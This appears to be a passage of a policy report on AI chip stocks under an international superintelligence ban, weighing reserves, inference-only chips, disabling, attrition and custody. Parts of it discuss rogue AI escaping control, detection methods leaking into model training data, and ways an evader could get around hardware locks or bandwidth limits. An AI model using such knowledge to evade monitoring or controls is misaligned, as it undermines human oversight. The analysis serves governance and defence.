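Which responses can still work depends on when the cheating is discovered. Suppose that members discover a ten-year project after two years and disable 54 of its 60 sites, leaving the cheat with 30,000 chips, a tenth of what it had. If the speed of research is proportional to the square root of computing power, the remaining eight years of work would take 25. If it is directly proportional to computing power, they would take 80. Even an incomplete attack would therefore give members many years to deal with the rest through sanctions and intelligence work, and they could do all of this without a large stock of chips.

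If the same attack comes after the cheat has finished its system, the 30,000 remaining chips are no longer needed for research. If each copy of the system needs 16 chips, they can run nearly 1,900 copies. The cheat may also have sent copies elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop a system is before it becomes superintelligent.

A defensive stock of chips would be most useful between these two cases, when the cheat has a system somewhat better than the permitted models and still controls it. Members could then repair software faster than the cheat could exploit it, and search for the remaining sites. How long that period lasts depends partly on whether the ban freezes lawful AI at today's level. If it does, the cheat pulls further ahead of the defenders every year. Under an arrangement like Plan A, the permitted models keep improving, so the defenders stay useful for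 longer, but inspectors have stronger models to watch.

Preparing to deal with an AI that has escaped control takes far fewer chips than fighting an ongoing cyber conflict. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends disciplined monitoring, dedicated teams with resources already in place, and a machine cut off from outside networks, where researchers could study how a rogue AI behaves. It also warns that developers now train AI on the methods defenders use to detect malicious behaviour, and on public discussions of how to counter it. Researchers would therefore have to keep some findings out of the training data of the models they hoped to catch.

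## Keeping the means to lift the ban lawfully

A ban could also end because its members agree that it is no longer necessary. They could then probably resume large-scale AI development within weeks if the old chips were still in storage, but they would have to wait for new ones if the old chips had been destroyed. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping such a choice open.

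### What an open choice is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974). In their example, a government is deciding whether to build on a stretch of wilderness. If it waits, it can still build later, but once it has built, it cannot restore the wilderness. They showed that a government expecting to learn more about the wilderness's value should be slower to build than its current best estimate suggests, even if it is indifferent to risk.

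Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, but next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building at once is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the freedom to wait is worth $173.

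Destroying the chips can't be undone until factories have made replacements, so a government that expects to learn whether superintelligence can be made safe has a reason to put off destruction. But keeping the chips could also lead to something irreversible if somebody used them to build a superintelligence that nobody could control. Whatever the government learned after that would no longer matter.

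### When keeping the chips pays

The two dangers can be compared in one inequality. Keeping the chips pays if

q × B × D > m × L + k

where

- q is the chance that members lawfully lift the ban while the chips are still useful
- B is the yearly benefit of resuming AI development
- D is the number of years that the kept chips save
- m is the added chance of misuse because the chips exist
- L is the loss from that misuse
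- k is the cost of guarding the chips.

D depends mainly on whether the chip factories survive. If they do, they could replace the whole stock in about a year, so the kept chips save a year at most. If governments have dismantled the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but the kept chips would wear out before then if they were running. If they last five years in use, D is about five. Owners could make the stock last longer by running half of it at a time, but they would get less benefit each year.

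Suppose a ban is meant to last ten years, the factories have been dismantled, and there is an even chance that members lift the ban on time. Resuming is worth $1 trillion a year, a little under 1 per cent of world output. Guarding the chips costs $5 billion a year, or $0.05 trillion over the decade. Misuse would cost $1,000 trillion, or eight to nine years of world output. The expected benefit of keeping the chips is 0.5 × $1 trillion a year × 5 years, or $2.5 trillion. Keeping them is worthwhile if it adds less than about 0.25 percentage points to the chance of misuse.

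For a permanent ban, q should be close to zero, though not exactly zero, because later leaders may change their minds. The table uses 2 per cent over the same ten years, after which the guards scrap the chips.

| Ban | Factories | Expected benefit of keeping | Keeping pays if the added chance of misuse is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | Dismantled | $2.5 trillion | 1 in 400 |
| Ten years | Still running | $0.5 trillion | 1 in 2,200 |
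| Permanent | Dismantled | $0.1 trillion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Permanent | Still running | $0.02 trillion | Never, because guarding costs more |

These inputs are guesses, and people with different views of AI would choose very different ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects lawful AI to bring double-digit and even triple-digit yearly growth. If resuming were worth $20 trillion a year, the limit in the top row would rise to 1 in 20. But $1,000 trillion is far too low a figure for the loss from human extinction, and a figure a hundred times as large would lower the limit from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000.

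The added chance of misuse, m, could also be negative. If the kept chips deter cheating or help members defend themselves, they might prevent more disasters than they cause. Keeping them could then be worthwhile even under a permanent ban. The sign of m therefore matters more than the exact value of anything on the left-hand side.

### How kept chips age

Almost all the evidence on how long AI chips last comes from chips in heavy use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Meta's training on about 16,000 H100s, and attributes 58.7 per cent of them to problems with the chips or their memory. That is about ten such faults a year per hundred chips. Some of those chips presumably worked again after a restart, so the rate of permanent failure was probably lower.

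A longer record exists for Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia processors that ran for nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) analysed more than 100,000 processor-years of service and found that reliability depended strongly on how well the cooling system removed heat. The operators needed three rounds of repairs to keep the machine running. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thought such chips mostly break after about five years of use, but gave no source. Google has reported running some of its own AI chips for seven or eight years.

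Company accounts are a poor guide to how long chips physically last. Large cloud companies have recently depreciated their servers over five or six years, which is how long they expect the equipment to be worth running. A chip that no longer brings in enough revenue to cover its electricity may still work normally.

Chips in storage should last longer than chips in use, because they produce no heat. But capacitors, connectors, cooling seals and backup batteries deteriorate even with the power off, and a data centre needs all of them. No one seems to have published measurements of AI chips stored for a decade. Guards could measure the failure rate by switching on a random sample each year. If 2 per cent of the chips failed annually, 82 per cent would still work after ten years and 67 per cent after twenty. If the rate were 10 per cent, as high as the fault rate in Meta's training run, 35 per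 cent would still work after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty.

Obsolescence has been faster than either of these rates. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, can perform about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the H100, released in 2022, about 990 trillion. If chips kept improving eightfold every five years, a ten-year-old chip would be one sixty-fourth as fast as a new one. Members with working factories would then have little reason to restart the old chips.

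A ban can, however, keep stored chips from becoming obsolete. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research into faster or more efficient AI chips, mainly because efficient chips use less electricity and are easier to hide. This would also keep the stored chips the best available, so their value would fall only as they broke. The option to use them if the ban is lifted would then last for perhaps ten or twenty years, depending on how quickly chips fail in storage, which nobody has measured.

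### Who could lift the ban, and on what test

Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest some conditions for lifting the ban they propose. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, should have had years of success in solving such problems. Experts should agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. There should be strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring. World leaders might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power.

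The hardest condition to judge is whether a method would work on a superintelligence, since nobody can test that without building one. Members would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. They would lose more by destroying the chips if they trusted mainly the experiments, which need computing power.

The AI Futures Project's plan would rely heavily on chips. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, AIs at about the level of the best human experts would spend around ten years on alignment research in guarded data centres. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people who work with AIs in this way to settle on wrong answers, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion trusts only more theoretical research, which he thinks will have little use for large-scale computing for a few more decades. If he is right, destroying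 the chips would hardly delay the point at which members could safely lift the ban, whereas if the AI Futures Project is right, it might prevent them from ever doing so.

Someone must then decide whether the test has been met. In the MIRI draft, only the Executive Council can amend the agreement, and it needs consensus. Other members can send recommendations, which the council may ignore, and they attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it resists short-term pressure to loosen the limits. But it would also let either the United States or China keep the ban in force after everyone else had concluded that ending it was safe.

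A larger council with a supermajority rule could be more likely to lift the ban when the test has been met and less likely to lift it when it hasn't. Suppose each member has an 80 per cent chance of judging that the test has been met when it has, and a 20 per cent chance when it hasn't. A council of two that needs both votes would lift the ban 64 per cent of the time in the first case and 4 per cent of the time in the second. A council of 15 that needs ten votes would lift it 94 per cent of the time in the first case and almost never in the second. This assumes that members judge independently. If most of them voted with Washington or Beijing, the larger council would be little better than the smaller one.

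A supermajority requirement can also make a temporary ban last much longer than planned. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and promised to review the decision by 1990. Lifting the suspension takes three quarters of the votes, and opponents of the suspension have never had that many. Japan tried again in 2018, lost by 41 votes to 27, left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

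The other lawful way out is for one state to withdraw, as Japan did. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member alone judges whether they have. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it the day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed it had only one day of the notice period left.

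The MIRI draft uses the same test, but a state that withdrew under its rules would have to surrender or disable its chips, so it would gain nothing from having kept them. Keeping chips therefore has option value only if the Executive Council lifts the ban for everyone.

Article X also required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, where a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

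### Whether a long pause would last

The AI Futures Project wants to plan the end of the pause from the start. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare. His colleague Thomas Larsen spoke of spreading the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The group does not want to wait much longer than that, mainly because it expects a long agreement to collapse.

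Astral Codex Ten supports this view with two examples. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The essay concludes that members should get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two. It adds that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, build up while the world waits for AI that might help prevent them.

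These examples are selective. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975, although states have violated both. Like them, an AI ban would have many members, but it would depend on two rival powers, as the START treaties did. The AI Futures Project gives even odds that its deal would fail by 2040, about a decade after taking full effect. If those odds held in every decade, a ban would have a 3 per cent chance of surviving for fifty years.

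If the ban collapsed, the kept chips would be just as useful in a renewed race as they would be after a lawful end to the ban. Even odds of collapse over a decade imply a chance of about 7 per cent each year. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year that members lift the ban lawfully, then after ten years there is a 42 per cent chance that it has collapsed and a 30 per cent chance that members have lifted it. On these assumptions, a government that kept its chips for use after a lawful end to the ban would be more likely to see them used in a renewed race.

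Someone in the AI Futures Project's discussion had the same fear of collapse but proposed destroying a large part of the existing chips, the chip factories and the most advanced lithography machines, and dispersing the teams that run them. He expected that developers would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train leading models again, giving governments time to revive the agreement. He also hoped that a century of waiting would make the great powers as friendly as France and Germany have become since 1926. Another participant replied that postponing enormous economic growth by a hundred years would be far costlier than postponing it by ten.

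Kokotajlo thought the proposal might be as good as his own or better. His main worry was a secret project with 100,000 chips. He imagined that in 2040 talks on how to restart AI would still be dragging on while the project came within a few years of automating AI research. His scenario is an argument for agreeing on the test and the voting rules before anyone destroys any chips.

A failed pause could leave the world worse off than no pause, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. Supporters might have used up their political influence, cautious developers might have lost their lead, and more chips might be available for a faster, more dangerous race. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports one answer, called mutually assured compute destruction, in which the chips are kept while the deal holds but destroyed if it breaks down. In principle, this would preserve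 the option of lifting the ban lawfully without supplying chips for a renewed race, but governments would have to destroy the chips just when they most wanted them.

A large kept stock could also make members reluctant to lift the ban. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* points out that AI could improve almost overnight if developers were suddenly free to use all the available computing power. People who feared this might keep extending the pause. Members could reduce the fear by releasing the chips in batches, for example 5 per cent every six months, with a review after each. The full release would then take ten years, about as long as rebuilding the industry.

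The opposite worry is that a clear way to lift the ban would tempt members to lift it too early. At $30,000 for each H100-equivalent, the stock of chips projected for the end of 2026 would be worth about $1.6 trillion. If the owners wrote it off over six years, they would lose more than $250 billion a year while the chips stood idle. They would have a strong reason to lobby for ending the ban before the chips became worthless, whether or not alignment researchers had made any progress. If the chips were destroyed, their owners would have much less to recover by ending the ban.

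Governments could weaken this pressure by buying the chips when the ban began. They could also tie the ban's end to a test instead of a date, so that nobody could wait it out. But a test depends on somebody's judgement, which lobbyists can also try to influence. Soares nevertheless thinks a full shutdown "has a shot", and if he is right that it could last, members would have more time to resist the pressure.

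### The smallpox stocks

Governments have faced a similar choice with smallpox, and have argued for decades over whether to keep the last samples of the virus under guard. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The following year Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, caught the disease, probably from a laboratory in the same building, and died. In 1980 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared smallpox eradicated. Most laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, and by 1984 only two declared stocks remained, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia moved its stock to Siberia in 1994.

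A WHO committee recommended destroying both stocks by the end of 1993. In 1996 the Assembly set a new date, 30 June 1999. A month before that deadline, it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it extended their permission without setting a date for destruction. The Assembly considered the question again in 2007, 2011 and 2014 but did not set a date.

Supporters of destroying the virus argued that an accident or theft could restart smallpox in a population that had largely lost its immunity. Researchers had already sequenced the virus's genome, so they could do much of their work without live samples. Supporters of keeping the virus wanted live samples for developing drugs, vaccines and tests, in case an undeclared stock existed somewhere. They had good reason to worry, because a defector had revealed that the Soviet Union had made smallpox into a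 weapon. Scientists also used the live virus to test tecovirimat in the laboratory, and in 2018 American regulators approved it as the first drug for treating smallpox.

On 1 July 2014, workers clearing out a cold-storage room at a government laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland, found a cardboard box containing six forgotten vials of smallpox, probably from the 1950s. Two of them still contained live virus. The United States had unknowingly kept them for decades. If the World Health Assembly had enforced its 1999 deadline for destroying the known stocks, the world would have wrongly believed that no live samples remained.

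Destroying the two official smallpox stocks would be easier to reverse now than in the past. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported building horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from mail-ordered DNA for about $100,000. A skilled laboratory could probably recreate smallpox in a similar way. D in the inequality is therefore small, so keeping the virus for future research saves little time. But destroying it would not reliably prevent misuse either.

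Chips would be harder to replace than the virus, which can be rebuilt from its published sequence in an ordinary laboratory. Replacing them would take much longer if governments also dismantled the factories. Frozen virus can survive for decades, so the Assembly could repeatedly postpone its decision and still be able to keep or destroy it. Because chips wear out, governments that postponed a decision on stored chips for that long might have few working ones left.

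## Keeping a small reserve or replacing the chips

Governments reached a compromise on smallpox in which most laboratories gave up the virus and two kept it. Under a ban, they could similarly destroy most AI chips and keep a reserve. They could also disable the chips, replace them with ones that can only run existing models, or stop making new chips and let the old ones wear out.

### How large a reserve would have to be

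A reserve meant to catch up with a cheat has to be larger than the cheat's hidden stock, because the cheat has a head start. If planners wanted ten times as many chips as the 300,000 hidden in the earlier examples, they would need 3 million. That is 15 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and more than OpenAI was using at the time. The reserve would repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two days, compared with 19 days for the hidden chips.

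The table gives the results for other reserve sizes. Its last two columns show how long each reserve would need for a research project that would take the hidden chips ten years. One column is for the case where research speeds up in proportion to computing power, and the other is for the case where it speeds up only with the square root of computing power.

| Chips in reserve | Multiple of hidden stock | Grok 4 run | Ten-year project (proportional) | Ten-year project (square root) |
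|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1 | 19 days | 10 years | 10 years |
| 900,000 | 3 | 6 days | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 3 million | 10 | 2 days | 1 year | 3.2 years |
| 9 million | 30 | 15 hours | 4 months | 1.8 years |

These times show how quickly the reserve could respond to a cheater, but anyone who seized it could build the same system just as quickly. The reserve is needed only if the cheater's hidden chips are dangerous, and any reserve large enough to outmatch them would be even more dangerous if seized.

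Other governments would at least notice immediately if someone seized a reserve, whereas a hidden project might run for years. If the thief needed three years, those governments would have time to bomb the site or cut its power. But the thief would need that long only if the hidden project would need ten years. If better algorithms cut the hidden project's time to one year, the thief would need between five weeks and four months.

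Planners would also have to guess the size of the hidden stock. The AI Futures Project's range for a covert Chinese project is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's total, or 53,000 to 740,000 chips if the total is the stock projected for the end of 2026. A reserve ten times that size could be anywhere from about half a million to 7 million chips. If planners prepared for the top of the range and the hidden stock was at the bottom, they would have kept about 140 times as many chips as the cheat had.

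A reserve intended only for defence could be much smaller. On the earlier estimate, 10,000 chips could repair a billion lines of software in 12 days, and a thief would need 1.6 years to repeat the Grok 4 run on them. But a reserve of that size could not catch up with a secret project or keep pace with 300,000 chips attacking at once. The safety of any reserve large enough to do either must depend on its guards or on limits on what the chips can do.

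### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposes building such limits into the chips, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They call the plan a "hardwired pause". Three of the researchers, the Berkeley professors Barry Eichengreen (an economist), Will Fithian (a statistician) and Wesley Holliday (a philosopher), summarise how it would work in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, an article that Mint published in English.

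Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run approved models quickly but are impractical for training new ones. As production increased, owners would phase out the older chips so that nobody could use them in a renewed race. The version in Mint adds that some training-capable chips could go to internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared, transparent research. These preserves would be reserves, so the calculation above applies to them too.

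The authors think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Holliday told Nautilus that the ten-year figure assumes that the United States and China both take part, and that each wants to pause provided it can confirm that the other is pausing too.

More efficient training could shorten that decade a great deal. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If efficiency tripled every year, two such chips could do the same work in the same time after ten years. If it grew by 50 per cent a year, the work would take about 1,700 chips, which is around the size where MIRI becomes unsure that inspectors could find a cluster. *Is a pause enforceable* suggests that every policy of this kind may have a "breakdown point", a size below which training runs are too small to police. Having fewer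 chips for experiments would slow algorithmic progress, but preserving the full decade would probably also require legal limits on the research.

The authors warn that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough enough census of existing chips. Fithian is optimistic about the census because making, selling or writing off expensive equipment leaves records. A business that spends $10 million on computers will normally tell the tax authorities, since otherwise it loses a large deduction. That reasoning works well for private companies, but a government hiding its own chips doesn't need a deduction and may control the tax office.

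Fithian also told Nautilus that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Epoch AI's ownership figures for the end of 2025 support him, but its import data suggest that about 2 million H100-equivalents were in China, more than OpenAI's 1.7 million.

The case is strongest for declared chips. Eichengreen and colleagues expect that going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that an evader would have to disguise all that work as something else, such as inference. An evader with 300,000 undeclared chips would not need to disguise the work, but would have to keep the sites secret.

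The developers of approved frontier models would also face no new competitors during the pause, because nobody would be allowed to train a new one. The authors warn that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them.

### How inference-only chips work

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to produce Wx. Inference consists largely of repeating this step through all the layers. Training does the same and then works backwards from the errors in the output. If g is a column of numbers describing how the error depends on a layer's output, the chip calculates Wᵀg for the layer before, and gxᵀ to find how each weight should change. It then writes the new weights into memory.

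The backward steps of training are matrix multiplications, like the forward steps, so a chip that can multiply any matrices its software loads can in principle train a model. To prevent this, designers have to take away something other than matrix multiplication, such as the ability to change the weights, the memory for intermediate results or the fast links to other chips. Holliday describes the chips as restricting certain operations that training needs, and how well the restriction holds depends on which operations those are.

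Most existing inference chips are too flexible to rule out their use for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Etched's Sohu as examples of specialised hardware, but says owners could probably repurpose some inference chips for training without much effort. A 2023 blog post describes using Inferentia for training. Chips that perform operations in a fixed order may be harder to convert. The paper rates making inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years and predicts that others will put substantial effort into overcoming the chips' limits.

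The most restrictive design builds one model's architecture and weights into the circuits. Such a chip can't load a different model or store changed weights. Eichengreen and colleagues say that model-specific chips already exist but don't appeal much to buyers because developers replace frontier models so often. A pause would remove that problem. But if researchers later discovered that the approved model was dangerous, nobody could retrain the copies in the chips, and owners would have to add external filters or scrap the chips.

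A model can be made more capable even when its weights are fixed. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers do this by sampling many answers or letting the model reason for longer, sometimes using as much compute as a small training run. Someone with a million inference-only chips could also have the approved model design better algorithms for a secret training project. The choice of approved model therefore matters as much as the design of the chip.

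### Getting from the old chips to the new

If inference-only chips take one to four years to develop and factories then need about a year to replace the existing stock, training-capable chips will remain in use for two to five years. During that time, the hardware would not fully enforce the pause. Governments could require companies to use all their computing power for inference, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes as a stopgap. Inspectors would then have to tell inference from training on chips that can do both. Fithian says researchers have done a lot of work on tools for this but that making them solid will take time, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* reports no known prototype that meets the strict standards its author would want.

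People could do some of this work while the tools are unfinished. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with read-only access to their messages, code and records of computer use. The inspectors would make it hard for a known company to hide a training run, but they would not help find a project at an unknown site.

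Even after the old chips were gone, a government that left the agreement could order its own factories to go back to making chips capable of training. Wafers take roughly three months to pass through an advanced factory. A country with one per cent of projected world output would then need about six weeks to make 60,000 chips, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in a hundred days. It would therefore have the chips in four or five months, plus any time needed to prepare the production line.

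A working factory would also be harder to inspect than a closed one, because inspectors would have to check which chips it made as well as how many. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that the technology for verifying that a factory has shut down is ready. They give their middle grade, which means significant further effort is needed, to both inspecting a working factory and inference-only hardware.

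### Disabling the chips

The simplest way to disable chips is to cut their power and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort for states that do not trust other forms of monitoring, because a shutdown gives up all the economic benefits of inference. It works with current technology, but the owner can restart the chips in days or weeks.

Removing parts and storing them abroad keeps the chips out of use only until the owner finds substitutes. Replacing network switches and cables would probably take only months, since ordinary data centres use similar equipment and a state could stockpile spares in advance. High-bandwidth memory would be much harder to replace, but manufacturers bond it into the same package as the processor, so removing it would usually ruin the chip.

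Chips could still run models if the links between them were slowed. Suppose owners have to divide their chips into groups of 16, with fast links inside each group and a connection of one gigabit per second to the other groups. Each group trains its own copy of a model with 50 billion parameters and sends its changes, about 100 gigabytes, to the rest, which takes 13 minutes. The groups would spend 99 per cent of their time waiting if they had to do this after every ten-second training step, but only 14 per cent if they could work for 500 steps between exchanges.

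Training methods of the second kind are improving quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small, but they make a bandwidth limit seem less likely to keep working. The paper adds that nobody has published a quantitative analysis of which limit would stop frontier training while still permitting other scientific computing. The arrangement in the example resembles a proposal called "Fixed Set", which would let only preauthorised groups of chips communicate at full speed, but the hardware to enforce it does not yet exist.

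Locks inside the chips could in theory be more precise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" made up partly of caps on the number of operations, restrictions on which models a chip can run, and offline licensing. Under offline licensing, a chip performs a set amount of work and then stops until it receives a new permit, which its circuits check for a valid digital signature. The issuer can therefore disable the chip by not issuing another permit. According to the paper, some of the hardware mechanisms are not ready to deploy.

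*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that enforcement mechanisms are still mostly policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build. It describes a switch that shuts down the whole chip as too drastic for many threats, and argues for chips that normally run at full speed and slow down only when necessary.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites an estimate of two to five years to develop locks that would resist a capable state acting covertly. It expresses the hope that owners could then retrofit existing chips within one or two years if inspectors were already tracking them. On those figures, the locks would be installed three to seven years after work began, when many of the chips now in use would be close to wearing out, so they are more promising for future chips than for existing ones.

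Nobody knows how long a lock would delay an owner who tried to break it. The owner would have skilled engineers, physical possession of the chips, and thousands of spares to ruin while learning how. If the engineers found a method that worked on every chip, the whole stock could return to use almost at once. Lawful users would face hardly any delay, since the holders of the licensing keys could issue new permits in minutes.

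### Letting the stock wear out

Governments could instead end the production of AI chips and let owners use the ones they have until they fail. The closest published plan is Barnett and colleagues' moratorium on chip production. Its main attraction is that rival states can easily check for themselves that nobody is making advanced chips. *We need a hardware moratorium now* makes the same argument, that a chip factory is much harder to hide than a data centre.

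Ending chip production would also remove a weakness of a pause that lets factories keep running. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that if both sides keep adding chips while they hold back AI development, a secret project can reach the paused frontier sooner, even though neither side has gained a lead in capability. In the paper's model, the agreement is supportable only through month 31.8 even if the cost of monitoring is halved, whereas Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

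Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even if nobody governed the existing chips. They wrote in 2025 and assumed that the world had not yet built enough hardware for dangerous AI. That has become less certain as the stock of chips has grown. If all the chips projected for the end of 2026 could work together at half speed, they would finish a training run a thousand times the size of Grok 4's in under four months. A government that waits for the existing chips to wear out therefore still has to inspect them until they do.

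The delay before anyone could rebuild depends on which factories close. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest AI chip designers used about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production. Governments could therefore close the packaging and memory lines that serve AI and let most processor factories keep supplying phones and laptops. The paper says that new packaging and memory facilities take several years to build. If the old lines had been dismantled, anyone who broke the ban would need years to rebuild them, though probably less than the decade or more that people expect for the entire supply chain.

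Few proposals detail how to do this. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight plans for verifying or enforcing a ban. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only three include factory inspections and only two include caps on chip production.

Attrition avoids the argument over who disarms first, because everyone's chips fail at roughly the same rate and no state loses much in a single month. But as declared chips fail, hidden ones slowly become a larger share of the world's working chips, as they would at once if the declared chips were destroyed. Suppose a cheat has hidden 1.5 per cent of the world's chips and keeps them switched off. If 20 per cent of the remaining declared chips and 2 per cent of the remaining hidden ones fail each year, the cheat has 10 per cent of the world's working chips after ten years and 47 per cent after twenty.

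### The four courses compared

The table assumes that research on 300,000 hidden chips would take ten years and that a reserve contains 3 million.

| Course | Breakout time | Defensive use | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited reserve | One to three years for anyone who seizes it | Enough for software repair and for a long conflict with a small cheat | Inspectors can count it easily, but must also confirm the destruction of the rest |
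| Inference-only chips | Little change until the old chips are gone, then about five extra months to make new ones | Good, though the models stay the same | Hard, because it needs a census, checks on old chips and inspection of working factories |
| Disabling | Extra days or weeks for sealed chips, months if parts are abroad, unknown for locks | None until a restart, unless owners have only slowed the links | Easy if the power is off, hard for locks |
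| Attrition | Grows as chips fail, with years of extra delay if packaging and memory lines are gone | Good at first, then shrinking | Closed factories are easy to check, but working chips still need inspection |

Governments could combine some of these options, because they become available at different times. They could seal most of the chips as soon as inspectors arrived and keep enough running for essential services until inference-only chips were ready. But they would have to decide early whether to keep the factories open, because the hardwired pause requires factories to make the replacement chips, while attrition works only if they close. If governments dismantled the packaging and memory lines and later changed their minds, they might wait years for the new chips while the old ones wore out.

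## Which state or body could hold the chips

Every option that keeps chips, even for the few years before replacements arrive, needs a custodian, meaning the state, firm or international body that physically controls them. The custodian can also break the agreement, so the other members are safe only if they can notice the breach, decide how to respond and act before the custodian has done much with the chips.

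### Possession and the power to use

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its soil. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine had the world's third-largest arsenal but could not fire it. By some estimates, its engineers would have needed a year or more to take control. Ukraine gave up the warheads in return for security assurances, compensation and reactor fuel, and the last of them left for Russia in 1996.

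Several parties could divide control of AI chips. One state might own the building, another might supply the guards, and a third might hold the cryptographic keys needed to run the chips.

| Arrangement | Where the chips stand | Who guards them | Who holds the keys | What a defector must do first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present owners under inspection | Existing data centres | The owner and its government | The owner | Nothing, because the chips are running |
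| National storage under foreign seals | Sealed sites at home | The government, watched by inspectors | The government, unless parts or codes are abroad | Break the seals and reconnect the chips |
| International agency | The agency's own sites | The agency's guards | The agency | Storm the site and defeat the locks |
| Third-country hosting | A country within the rival's reach | The host | The rival, perhaps with the owner | Hold the site against the rival |
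| Shared control | Anywhere | Any of the parties | Several states jointly | Obtain enough keys or defeat the locks |

### Chips that stay at home

The MIRI draft leaves large data centres in private hands, and a host government that broke the agreement could order the companies to begin the forbidden work. Expelling the inspectors would alert other states, but a large site could pass the draft's training limit too quickly for them to prevent the first violation, so they could only interrupt the research that followed.

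Sealing the chips would add days or weeks to the time a government needs to put them back into use. Iran's quick return to its stored centrifuges suggests that such a delay would do little to stop a government that had decided to go ahead. Seals would also protect China less than the United States. Suppose again that a superintelligence would take ten years on 300,000 chips and that research speeds up with the square root of computing power. The work could be finished in under 11 months on the roughly 38 million chips in the United States at the end of 2026, but would take nearly two and a half years on the 5 million in China.

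Any forcible response would mean attacking a nuclear power's territory. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on what the US could do if China were about to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human intelligence. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but he calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon data centres and knocked some American military systems offline.

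Off switches built into the chips could help if a foreign state controlled the switches. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes American proposals for chips that report their location and that the United States could disable remotely. A bipartisan group led by Senator Tom Cotton has introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require the location checks. Location reports could reveal that someone had moved chips out of storage. But an off switch that only the United States controlled would restrain every owner except American ones, who have most of the chips.

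### The plans of 1946

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in early 1946, and its government knew this would not last. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the committee's panel of advisers, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

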